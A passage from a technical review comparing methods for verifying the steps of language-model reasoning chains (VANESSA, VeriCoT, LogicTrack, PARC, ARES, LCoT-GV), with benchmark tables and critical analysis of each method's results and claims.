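On EntailmentBank, DeBERTa instead did better than LINC. LINC stopped with an error on about 45% of the steps, compared with 24% to 30% on FOLIO. The researchers counted each error as a rejection, so LINC passed only about a quarter of the valid steps, while DeBERTa passed 87%.

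The parser that comes with ProntoQA uses no neural network. It works moderately well on ProntoQA's sentences but is almost useless elsewhere, because it can't handle other wording.

### VANESSA leaves the logic to a solver

Sadeddine and Suchanek built VANESSA to combine a classifier's tolerance for rewording with a solver's reliability. It breaks sentences only at logical words such as "and", "or", "if" and "every". The pieces remain ordinary statements, and a classifier checks which of them mean the same thing or imply one another.

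Take the second step of the *Zelda* chain. VANESSA first replaces any pronouns with the nouns they refer to. A parser and a set of hand-written patterns then turn the step into roughly these statements:

- A: The critics acclaimed the game *Legend of Zelda*.
- B: *Legend of Zelda* is a game.
- C: The critics acclaimed *Legend of Zelda*.
- D: *Legend of Zelda* sold a million units.
- E: A million copies of *Legend of Zelda* were sold.

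A is the first premise and E is the conclusion. The rule about acclaimed games becomes "if B and C, then D", with the game's name in place of "a game". The classifier finds that A entails B, A entails C, and D entails E, and VANESSA adds each of these as a rule. The solver can then derive B and C from A, D from B and C, and E from D.

The classifier only has to recognise that "sold a million units" and "a million copies were sold" mean the same thing, not apply the rule about acclaimed games or combine two premises. This is much closer to the examples it was trained on in SNLI and MNLI. A person can also check each of these small judgments, whereas a direct verdict from DeBERTa comes without reasons.

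The chain's first step should fail. The solver can derive "acclaimed or sold a million units" from the Top List rule, but that alone doesn't imply "acclaimed". The step could pass only if the classifier added a false entailment.

To limit such mistakes, VANESSA compares only selected pairs of statements, such as the result of one rule with the condition of another. Suppose the premises are "if A, then B" and C. If VANESSA also compared C with B, and the classifier labeled the pair as entailment, the solver could prove B without proving A.

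VANESSA's solver leaves out the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. This matters in practice because a single classifier error can create a contradiction. The solver also leaves out the part of classical logic that allows "if pigs can fly, the Earth orbits the Sun" simply because the second half is true. With DeBERTa, D on the three FOLIO sets is between 0.07 and 0.13 using a conventional solver and between 0.35 and 0.47 using VANESSA's own.

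### Fewer invalid steps get through

The benefit is clearest in the FOLIO chains written by the larger LLaMa3 model, because Sadeddine and Suchanek counted every invalid step that passed. About 406 of the 606 steps are valid. The numbers of valid steps that passed are estimated from recall.

| Checker | Valid steps passed, of 406 | Invalid steps passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa3-8B | 361 | 125 |
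| DeBERTa | 252 | 75 |
| VANESSA with LLaMa3-8B | 260 | 61 |
| VANESSA with DeBERTa | 227 | 36 |
| LINC | 223 | 31 |
| VANESSA with string matching | 106 | 1 |

Using DeBERTa inside VANESSA instead of on its own halves the number of invalid steps accepted and loses only about a tenth of the valid ones. D also rises on the other two FOLIO sets. This is good evidence that the same classifier works better on smaller questions, at least on puzzles in fairly natural language.

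The classifier still caused most of the mistakes, 27 of 36, and bad parsing caused the other nine. The classifier often errs because it relies on world knowledge. In one invalid step, the premises are that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete, and the conclusion is that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. VANESSA accepted the step because the language model it uses to check entailment classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing "Djokovic is a professional tennis player".

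The method also does worse than direct DeBERTa on EntailmentBank, with an average D of 0.26 against 0.56. The dataset's science sentences often combine in ways that "and", "or" and "if" don't capture, such as when a definition narrows what another sentence is about.

On ProntoQA, VANESSA with DeBERTa makes errors on 76% to 85% of steps. String matching causes errors on only 1%, so the problem must come from DeBERTa's judgments. Sadeddine and Suchanek don't explain it, but perhaps DeBERTa finds so many false relations among the invented words that the solver can't handle them.

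### VeriCoT looks for the missing premises

LINC can use only the premises it receives, but ordinary reasoning leaves many unstated. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) had a language model supply the missing premises. Their checker translates each step into a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The step follows from the established facts if those facts and the step's negation can't all be true.

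If the step neither follows from nor conflicts with the established facts, the language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. Z3 then checks whether the step follows when these premises are added. VeriCoT reports a failed step as contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The year of birth alone doesn't entail this, so the language model adds the following premise:

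age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

For Charlie in 2023, this gives 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the step passes. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the step said "at most 15". With this premise, VeriCoT should instead find the step unsupported, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15.

These are the results for chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers among those that pass | Right answers overall |
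|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Without the added premises, only 0.6% to 3.3% of chains pass. Almost every chain therefore leaves something unstated, even on ProofWriter.

Passing is a useful sign of a correct answer on ProofWriter, but the evidence is weak elsewhere. About 86 BioASQ chains pass, and only two or three more of them have correct answers than expected from the overall accuracy. On SARA, the difference is about four chains out of 56.

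Failing is much weaker evidence about the answer than passing. On BioASQ and SARA, about 80% of the chains that fail have the right answer. Some of these may contain real errors, but others fail for trivial reasons. One tax-law chain failed because VeriCoT's formal language can't express the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which wasn't needed for the answer. Feng and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human labels for the steps, so their results don't show how often VeriCoT is right about a step.

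Showing the model its failed checks and asking it to revise its reasoning chains raised the verification pass rate on ProofWriter from 45.2% to 60.1%. The accuracy of its answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%.

### LogicTrack checks each step as the model writes it

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, moved the check into the writing of the chain, so that a bad step can't mislead the steps after it. GPT-4o-mini translates each new step, and Z3 checks whether it follows. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the step's premises come from the problem or are acceptable common knowledge. LogicTrack combines the two results into one score:

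score = λ × (premises acceptable) + (1 − λ) × (conclusion follows)

Each part of the score is 1 for yes and 0 for no, but the second part gets partial credit if the solver can't decide the step. If the step's score is below 0.8, or the average so far is below 0.5, the model gets a short description of the problem and rewrites the step. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring version and moves on.

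The table shows average results on eight datasets without and with LogicTrack, in percent:

| Model | Right answers | Steps that fail the check | Right answer and every step passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 → 78.5 | 37.3 → 19.0 | 21.5 → 46.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 → 70.4 | 38.3 → 25.7 | 26.1 → 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 → 81.1 | 62.7 → 54.8 | 19.4 → 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 → 56.8 | 41.7 → 18.7 | 9.2 → 32.8 |

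The last two columns are weaker evidence than they look, because LogicTrack makes the model rewrite steps until they pass a check, and Hu and colleagues then measure success with the same kind of check. A model could improve its score by writing sentences that are easier to translate.

Answer accuracy is a more independent measure, and it rises much less for three of these four models. The solver may contribute little even to that gain. Hu's team tested each half of the score separately on SARA. Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.9% of the questions correctly without LogicTrack, 64.0% with only the premise check and 62.5% with only the solver.

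### How often solvers agree with people

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a logic solver's labels with human ones. They used GPT-4o to translate chains from ten language models into formal logic, and a theorem prover called Vampire to label each step as true, false or unknown given the puzzle. Three of the researchers labelled the steps of 600 chains by hand. Against these labels, the prover's average macro-F1 was 94 on ProntoQA, 91 on ProofWriter and 84 on FOLIO. As LLM judges, GPT-4o scored between 45 and 49, and DeepSeek-R1 between 38 and 61.

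The gap probably makes the judges look worse than they were. Most of GPT-4o's scores on ProntoQA are just under 50. A judge gets such a score when nearly all the steps are true and it mislabels a few of them, because its F1 on the rare or absent class is zero.

The system also used the known answers to the puzzles, which wouldn't be available in practice. If the prover's verdict on a puzzle's final question disagreed with the known answer, GPT-4o translated everything again, up to three times in all. Even so, the system failed to assess 32% of the FOLIO chains, compared with about 1% in the other two datasets. Zheng and colleagues traced most failures to translation. In one case, GPT-4o translated "or" as "and". In another, it used two different names for the same property, so the prover couldn't connect the two sentences.

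Their test also differs from a test of validity because it compares each step with all the premises of the puzzle rather than with the ones the step cites. A badly argued step therefore passes if its conclusion follows from the puzzle in some other way.

### A failed check can be a translation error

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined why checks fail. They used P-FOLIO, in which people solved FOLIO puzzles step by step and listed the premises for each step. FOLIO already provides formulas for the puzzles, so o3-mini had to translate only each step's conclusion. Z3 tested 1,305 steps, and 230 failed.

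Ansari and Liza ran the failed steps again with all the puzzle's premises, and 191 passed. The conclusions of these steps followed from the puzzle, but the person hadn't listed every premise needed. For example, one person concluded that some German politician had sat in two parliaments, but cited only the premise about the parliaments and left out the premise that the man was a German politician. The step is strictly invalid, but few readers would object to it.

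The researchers then read the remaining 39 steps:

| Cause of the failure | Steps |
|---|---|
| The person reasoned badly | 21 |
| o3-mini translated the step wrongly | 11 |
| FOLIO's own formula was wrong | 7 |

So even when a conclusion didn't follow from the full set of premises, errors in the formulas were the cause nearly half the time. In one case, the premise was that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program, and the step was that Wildfeed is a program. FOLIO's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property that something has, while o3-mini treated it as the name of a thing. Z3 couldn't connect the two formulas, so an obviously valid step failed.

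Faulty formulas are probably more common in ordinary use. Ansari and Liza had already excluded 354 puzzles whose formulas didn't support the official answer, compared with 409 puzzles whose formulas did. VeriCoT and LogicTrack also have to translate the premises, which creates more chances for errors.

Steps that pass can also be mistranslated. Ansari and Liza checked 50 of them and found that 46 translations were faithful. Three of the others made a stronger claim than the original sentence. If the premises are translated correctly, such a step is still valid, because the original claim follows from the stronger one. The fourth confused a property with a thing, as in the Wildfeed case, and an error like that could let an invalid step through.

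## ARES: errors that carry over from one step to the next

A checker that takes earlier steps as premises will tend to pass a propagated error, a step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong one. Two systems from 2025 try to catch these errors. PARC finds the premises of each step and marks every step that rests on a faulty one. ARES checks the chain repeatedly, leaving doubtful steps out of the premises more often than trustworthy ones. ARES does far better than simpler methods on artificial chains full of propagated errors, but it has no clear lead on two benchmarks of more ordinary reasoning. Both systems rely on prompted language models, so their scores are not evidence of how well DeBERTa would do.

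### Which earlier statements to use as premises

DebugML, a research blog on which the makers of ARES explain their method, gives a short example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A faulty chain correctly calls the numerator x and the denominator 3x − 7, and then continues:

- Step 3: x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. This is ungrounded, because the problem says 2/5.
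- Step 4: 5x = 9x − 20. This is invalid, because step 3 gives 9x − 21.
- Step 5: x = 5. This follows from step 4, but the right answer is 14.

If the premises include all earlier steps, step 5 passes, because step 4 entails it. A logic solver would make the same mistake.

One of ROSCOE's scores compares a step with one sentence of the problem at a time. Comparing step 5 this way also misses the error, because x = 5 conflicts only with the two facts combined.

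A checker could instead use the whole problem text and none of the steps as premises. This keeps out the errors in steps 3 and 4, but the classifier then has to do all the algebra at once. It might reject x = 5, but it might also reject x = 14.

### PARC checks each step against its own premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Their method, PARC, uses a language model to identify these premises. Larger models rarely miss one. GPT-4o, for example, found 94% of the premises in reasoning chains for GSM8K problems and 90% for the harder MATH problems.

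Asking about one pair of steps at a time worked less well. On GSM8K chains with correct answers, the share of GPT-4o's chosen premises that were right fell from 89% to 75%. The model tended to include indirect premises, as if step 5 above rested directly on step 3.

PARC then uses the model to check the step alone for mathematical errors, and to check whether the step is consistent with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps. If a step passes both checks but has a faulty premise, the program marks it as a propagated error.

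To test this, Mukherjee's team had Llama 3.1 8B write reasoning chains for four sets of maths problems. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into some correct chains and rewrite the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the steps, and when two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they found problems with five of the error labels. Of the 1,505 faulty steps, 741 were propagated errors, so a benchmark that labels only the first mistake leaves out a large share of the faulty steps.

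The figures below are the percentages of steps that each model labelled correctly in GSM8K chains with wrong answers:

| Model and premises | Correct steps | Steps with a new error | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, PARC | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, PARC | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

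Mukherjee and colleagues report an overall accuracy gain of 6 to 16 percentage points. Their full results range more widely, from a gain of 17 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K to a loss of 5 for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. On MATH chains with correct answers, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 91% to 51%. Giving a weak model fewer premises evidently made it reject many good steps.

Part of the gain may come from how PARC divides the task, rather than from better premises. When the model was given all earlier steps as context, it had to choose between "correct" and three kinds of error in a single answer. PARC asks separate questions and uses a program to identify propagated errors. The model doesn't have to recognise these errors itself, which probably accounts for much of the improvement in the last column. A fairer comparison would give the model all the earlier steps but keep PARC's separate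 questions.

PARC also accepts or rejects each step outright. If the model wrongly rejects an early step, the program rejects every later step that depends on it.

### How ARES scores a chain

ARES replaces these firm verdicts with probabilities. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, separate the statements given in the problem from the steps the model derived. ARES then goes through the chain many times. Each pass, or sample, works as follows:

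1. Keep each statement from the problem with a fixed probability, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Give the kept statements to an entailment model and ask how likely they are to entail the first step.
3. Keep that step with the probability the model gave. A step that gets 0.3 stays among the premises in about 30% of such cases.
4. Score the next step against everything kept so far in this sample, and continue to the end of the chain.

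A step's final score is its average entailment probability over all the samples. The average estimates this sum:

τₖ = Σ E(C(α), step k) × Pr(α), over all selections α

Here α is one selection of the earlier statements and steps, C(α) is the text of that selection, E is the entailment model's probability, and Pr(α) is how likely ARES is to arrive at the selection. If the problem has ten statements, the tenth step has nineteen possible premises, which allow 2¹⁹ (524,288) selections. ARES samples from these instead of going through them all.

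Suppose step 4 of the fraction chain stays among the premises in 10% of samples, and step 5 gets 0.95 when step 4 is included and 0.05 when it isn't. Step 5's score is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14. A checker that always used all earlier steps would give it 0.95.

### What the guarantee covers

You and colleagues prove how many samples are enough. For a chain of m derived steps, an error of at most ε in every score, and a probability of at most δ that any score misses by more than that, the number of samples N must satisfy:

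N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is far from its expected value. For one step, the probability of being off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). Summing over m steps gives 2m·exp(−2Nε²), which is at most δ when N meets the bound.

For ten steps, an allowed error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, ARES needs ln(200) / 0.02 samples, which rounds up to 265. Fifty steps would need only 346, because the number of steps appears inside the logarithm. The allowed error has a much larger effect, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the requirement for ten steps to 17 samples.

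The guarantee covers only sampling error, the gap between the estimated score and the score ARES would get by evaluating every selection with the same entailment model. If that model gave every step a probability of 1, every sample would agree and the estimate would be exact, even for a chain full of mistakes. The phrase "soundness guarantees" in the paper's title therefore overstates what the theorem proves. You et al. acknowledge that a poorly calibrated entailment model makes the scores unreliable, and that ARES can only improve on a model that already judges entailment correctly.

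In practice, ARES made between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number of model calls, because the same premises and step often recur and the program can reuse the answer. For a ten-step chain, 31% would still be about 82 calls per step, whereas an LLM judge can assess the whole chain in one call. Using 17 samples instead of 265 lowered macro-F1 from 0.640 to 0.595 on PRMBench, but changed it by about 0.02 or less on the other three benchmarks.

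### Four steps of a ClaimTrees chain

You et al. built the ClaimTrees dataset to test propagated errors. Each problem gives a starting symbol and rules for getting from one symbol to another. The chain applies the rules in turn, but one rule it uses is missing from the problem. The step that uses this rule and every later step count as unsound.

In one example, the problem gives D8 and a list of rules that lead from D8 to AZ. It also has a rule from SG to C6, but none from AZ to SG. These are the scores for steps 5 to 8, with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model and as the judge:

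| Step | Sound? | ARES | All earlier steps | Problem text only | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: from VD to H3 | Yes | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6: from H3 to AZ | Yes | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7: from AZ to SG | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8: from SG to C6 | No | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All four methods reject step 7, whose rule doesn't exist. Step 8 applies a real rule, but that rule needs SG, which the chain never validly derived. When all earlier steps are used as premises, the model accepts step 8 because step 7 supplies SG. ARES has already dropped step 7, so no premise supplies SG and it rejects step 8. The method that uses only the problem text also rejects step 8, but it wrongly rejects step 5 as well. It then accepts step 6, which takes one more rule to reach than step 5, so the model can't have been following the derivation reliably.

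ARES scores the sound steps below 1 partly because it leaves out each statement from the problem in 5% of samples. Step 5 depends on one fact and five rules, and all six are present in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of samples. This penalty grows with the length of the chain. You's team also tried always keeping these statements, which raised macro-F1 from 0.929 to 0.971 on chains of 30 steps.

Step 7 is valid but ungrounded. ClaimTrees steps state the rule they use, so "I have AZ, I use the rule from AZ to SG, now I have SG" is a valid inference from a made-up premise. This is why ReCEval's within-step score is 1.00 for all four steps. ClaimTrees therefore tests whether a checker detects a missing rule and also flags the later steps that depend on it, but not whether it can judge difficult inferences.

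### Results with GPT-4o-mini

The next table gives macro-F1 on four datasets, with a cutoff tuned for each method and dataset. CaptainCookRecipes resembles ClaimTrees, but its rules are the steps of real recipes and the missing item is usually an ingredient.

| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| All earlier steps | 0.596 | 0.699 | 0.491 | 0.428 |
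| Problem text only | 0.484 | 0.594 | 0.619 | 0.589 |
| ROSCOE, between steps | 0.489 | 0.571 | 0.430 | 0.483 |
| ROSCOE, against the problem | 0.570 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.361 |
| ReCEval, within a step | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.336 | 0.396 |
| ReCEval, across steps | 0.465 | 0.483 | 0.513 | 0.361 |
| LLM judge | 0.643 | 0.381 | 0.628 | 0.530 |

You et al. write that ARES has the best macro-F1 on both PRMBench and DeltaBench, but their table puts the LLM judge slightly ahead on PRMBench. Neither that difference nor ARES's lead on DeltaBench means much. ARES leads the method that uses all earlier steps by only 0.009 on DeltaBench, while each score varies by about 0.03 between test splits.

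The paper's main claim is that ARES leads by an average of 8.2 points. That is about the average gap between ARES and the best alternative on each dataset, and the ClaimTrees dataset accounts for roughly 85% of it.

The ROSCOE and ReCEval rows come from reimplementations. According to the paper's appendix, You's team applied both systems' rules by prompting a language model to judge entailment or contradiction, instead of running the DeBERTa classifiers that Golovneva's and Prasad's teams used. The rows therefore compare ways of choosing premises and labels with the model held constant. They don't show how well a small classifier would perform.

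Some of the low scores come from checkers that barely distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. The within-step rule gave every DeltaBench step the same verdict, and its score of 0.416 is what a checker gets by passing every step. The LLM judge did no better on DeltaBench, at 0.381. You et al. report that it sometimes returned the wrong number of scores for a chain, so formatting errors may partly explain its result.

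### Longer chains

The advantage of ARES on ClaimTrees grows with the length of the chain. These are macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini, for the version of ARES that always keeps the statements from the problem:

| Steps | ARES | All earlier steps | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.673 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.387 | 0.482 |
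| 50 | 0.890 | 0.340 | 0.385 |

The scores in the middle column are roughly what a checker would get if it caught the first unsound step and passed every step after it. In a ten-step chain with five unsound steps, such a checker would have a macro-F1 of 0.52, close to the actual 0.538. As chains get longer, the first unsound step is a smaller share of the errors.

A further experiment confirms that propagation is the cause. You et al. inserted steps with made-up rules that no later step relied on. The simpler method, which uses all earlier steps as premises, then had a macro-F1 of at least 0.98, about the same as ARES. It therefore recognises made-up rules and fails only when later steps build on them.

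### Why the ordinary benchmarks show little difference

PRMBench and DeltaBench are poor tests of propagated errors, mainly because of how they label the steps after a mistake.

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write errors into correct solutions to maths problems. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, and volunteers who checked a tenth of them judged over 92% of the changes to be correct. A solution has 13.4 steps on average, and the first error comes around step 8. Only about one of the five or six later steps counts as wrong, so a checker that rejected everything built on the first error would probably lose points.

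PRMBench also counts redundant steps and circular arguments as errors, and about a quarter of its problems test for these. A redundant step may follow from what came before, so an entailment check would probably accept it.

DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains real mistakes. Its 1,236 long reasoning chains come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and cover maths, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections with errors. DebugML notes that these labels don't consistently treat propagated errors as unsound. If a later section follows correctly from a bad one and the annotator accepted it, the benchmark doesn't count ARES as correct for rejecting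 it.

You et al. also suggest that errors propagate less in naturally occurring chains. About half the faulty steps in the PARC data were propagated errors, which gives some reason to doubt this, although GPT-4o had planted the first mistake in nearly a third of those chains. There seems to be no large set of real chains in which people have labelled every propagated error.

DeltaBench does support checking a chain in parts. He and colleagues found that language models asked to find all the errors in a chain did worse as chains got longer, while models that scored one section after another stayed fairly stable. (Their best result, a macro-F1 of 40.8%, isn't comparable with the scores above, because they calculate F1 for each chain's faulty sections and then average over chains.)

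### Choosing the better of two chains

You et al. also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish an original PRMBench solution from its altered copy. When they averaged the scores of all steps, the simpler method of using all earlier steps as premises identified the original 79% of the time and ARES 73%. When they used only the last step's score, ARES was right 66% of the time and the simpler method 24%.

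The 24% is worse than guessing, probably because the last step often got the same score in both versions and a tie counted as a failure. If every step is judged as though the earlier ones were true, the last step's score carries little information about the rest of the chain. In ARES, it carries more because an earlier error lowers it. But if every step has been scored anyway, the scores can be averaged, and on this test averaging worked better with the simpler method than with ARES.

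### Other entailment models

ARES loses most of its advantage with a weaker model. When You and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees, with 0.723. On DeltaBench it scored 0.498, compared with 0.579 for using only the problem text. Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever step came next, so ARES seldom dropped anything.

ARES was also tested with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which is a language model trained to score the steps of a solution. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, ARES scored 0.733 with this model, compared with 0.715 for using all earlier steps. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 0.931 and 0.538. On PRMBench, the reward model did slightly better on its own (0.749) than inside ARES (0.736).

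The experiments did not test ARES with DeBERTa or RoBERTa. ARES could use either, since it needs only a probability for a premise and a hypothesis, and a small classifier would make it quick to run hundreds of samples. But DeBERTa tends to reject valid steps, and this would do more damage in ARES than in a single check. Although ARES stops errors in the chain from spreading, it carries the classifier's false rejections into the scores of later steps. Suppose a classifier gives a valid step 0.6 when its premises are present and 0 when one is missing, and each step needs the one before it. The first three steps then score 0.60, 0.36 and 0.22, although all of them are sound.

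## LCoT-GV: DeBERTa on the long traces of reasoning models

You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains of up to 50 steps. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work at length before answering, often write hundreds of steps. In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) ran DeBERTa on such traces and used its judgments to link steps together. A second network predicts from the linked steps whether the final answer is right, about as well as a system that relies on a large language model. The system doesn't treat DeBERTa's output as a verdict on any step, and the study doesn't measure whether DeBERTa judges individual steps correctly.

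### What changes in a long trace

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,260 traces into small units, mostly single sentences. On competition maths problems, traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged about 456 units. Computing ROSCOE's Self-Consistency score for a trace of that length would require comparing about 104,000 pairs of units, and a single false alarm can ruin the score.

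Many of the real contradictions are corrections. Suppose a model derives x = 5, writes "Wait, I subtracted wrongly", and then finds x = 14. The two values contradict each other, so a contradiction score falls, even though the second corrects the first. Models do this often. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 checks of the final answer per trace. When a check led to an explicit correction, the new step was more likely to be right than the one it replaced.

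Premises are also harder to find. A unit draws on only one or two earlier units on average, but these may be hundreds of units back, and the text just before a step may belong to an abandoned attempt. Some traces get stuck repeating the same steps hundreds or even thousands of times.

### LCoT2Tree uses a language model to build a tree

LCoT-GV's main point of comparison is LCoT2Tree, a method from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that relies on the language model DeepSeek-V3. The model first condenses a trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps. A program then splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Alternatively" and "Wait". Finally, DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch and labels it as continuing the previous thought, exploring an alternative, backtracking or verifying.

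A thought that moves on to a later step of the sketch becomes a child of the thought before it. Otherwise, it starts a new branch higher up. For instance, if the trace has reached step 3 and the next thought goes back to step 1, the new branch starts at the root.

A small graph network then uses the tree to predict whether the final answer is right. Its input includes features such as depth, number of branches and token counts, but none of the text. Across five reasoning models, its predictions were on average 5.6 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on trace length alone.

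### LCoT-GV replaces the language model with DeBERTa

Jaulmes and Alam split each trace at eight common keywords, including "So", "Actually", "Let's" and "Wait". For each new step, a program collects earlier steps that might be its parents. These are the last 30 steps of the current branch, any older steps on that branch with at least two entailment links to later steps, and every step in the graph that has no children yet. Steps without children are the ends of earlier lines of reasoning, which the model may return to much later.

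For each candidate, the program joins the last five steps of the candidate's branch into a premise, and a long-context version of DeBERTa compares this premise with the new step. A score above 0.7 can create an entailment link or a contradiction link. For each step, the program keeps only the highest-scoring links, at most three for entailment and two for contradiction. If four candidates entail a step with scores of 0.93, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.74, the program links only the first three. The branch with the highest entailment score becomes the current branch.

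Comparing every pair in a trace of 400 steps would take 79,800 runs of the classifier, while limiting each step to 30 candidates takes about 11,500, plus some for the branch points and childless steps. When a sequence of steps repeats, the program copies the links from its first occurrence. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pool of candidates, but a language model chooses the parents.

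The method still misses some kinds of support. Each premise comes from a single branch, so a step that combines results from two branches may not follow from either one. The candidate parents are all steps of the trace, so a step that depends directly on the question is given a parent only if an earlier step restates the relevant part of the question.

Another small model, MiniLM, turns the text of each step into a vector, and a graph attention network updates these vectors using the links:

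hᵢ′ = σ(Σ αⱼᵢ W hⱼ), summed over step i and the steps linked to it

Here hⱼ is the vector for step j, W is a learned matrix and σ is a simple non-linear function. The weights αⱼᵢ add up to 1 and depend on the steps and the type of link. After two such layers, a final classifier predicts whether the answer is right. The network can therefore learn whether a contradiction is a good or bad sign, which suits traces full of corrections.

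### Predicting whether the answer is right

Jaulmes and Alam collected 8,000 traces from three reasoning models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The traces came equally from four benchmarks: MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects). They trained on 80% of the traces, setting some aside for validation, and tested on the rest.

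The table gives the percentage of traces for which each method correctly predicted whether the final answer was right. The first three columns of figures average the results for QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The last column is for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | Length alone | LCoT2Tree | LCoT-GV | LCoT-GV, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
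| MATH | 75.0 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 76.5 |
| GPQA | 64.6 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 79.9 | 81.1 | 88.8 | 85.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.0 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 71.2 |
| Average | 69.6 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 77.9 |

LCoT-GV is clearly ahead on GPQA and code but clearly behind on MATH, where even trace length is a better predictor. Its average lead over LCoT2Tree on the four benchmarks is 1.0 point. The published lead is 1.9, but LCoT2Tree's published averages include a fifth test set that mixes the four, and LCoT-GV's do not.

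A one-point lead means little here. The figures for length and LCoT2Tree come from Jiang's paper, so they describe different traces from LCoT-GV's. If the LCoT-GV test set is evenly divided, it has only about 133 traces for each model and benchmark, and chance could easily produce a one-point gap. LCoT-GV leads by 3.2 points on QwQ-32B's traces but trails by 1.2 on those of the smaller DeepSeek model.

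The large gains on code and GPQA may also have little to do with reasoning. Jiang and colleagues note that their version of LiveCodeBench has only 167 problems, so 2,000 traces would mean about 12 per problem. Jaulmes and Alam followed the same procedure, and don't say whether they kept all the traces for a problem on one side of the split. If they didn't, a network that receives the text could recognise a problem from training and recall whether models usually get it wrong. This would help most on benchmarks with few problems, and GPQA has only a few hundred, while MATH and MMLU-Pro have thousands.

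### What the links contribute

Jaulmes and Alam also trained versions with some information removed or added. The figures below are averages over the three models. "Position data" means features such as a step's place in the trace and its number of parents and children.

| Version | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, both kinds of link | 72.4 | 78.5 | 87.6 | 69.7 | 77.0 |
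| Text, entailment links only | 70.5 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 68.9 | 75.6 |
| Text and position data, both kinds of link | 65.6 | 76.5 | 88.4 | 67.2 | 74.4 |
| Text and position data, entailment links only | 66.4 | 76.4 | 88.7 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| Position data without text, both kinds of link | 48.5 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

Removing the contradiction links lowers performance by 1.5 points when the network has only text features, but raises it by 0.8 when the network also has position data. The links therefore contribute little, if anything.

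Without the text, the network does no better than guessing except on code. Jaulmes and Alam conclude that most of the system's success comes from the meaning of the text. But this poor result is odd, because a step's place in the trace is closely related to the trace's length, and length alone is a useful predictor. The network may have failed to learn from these features.

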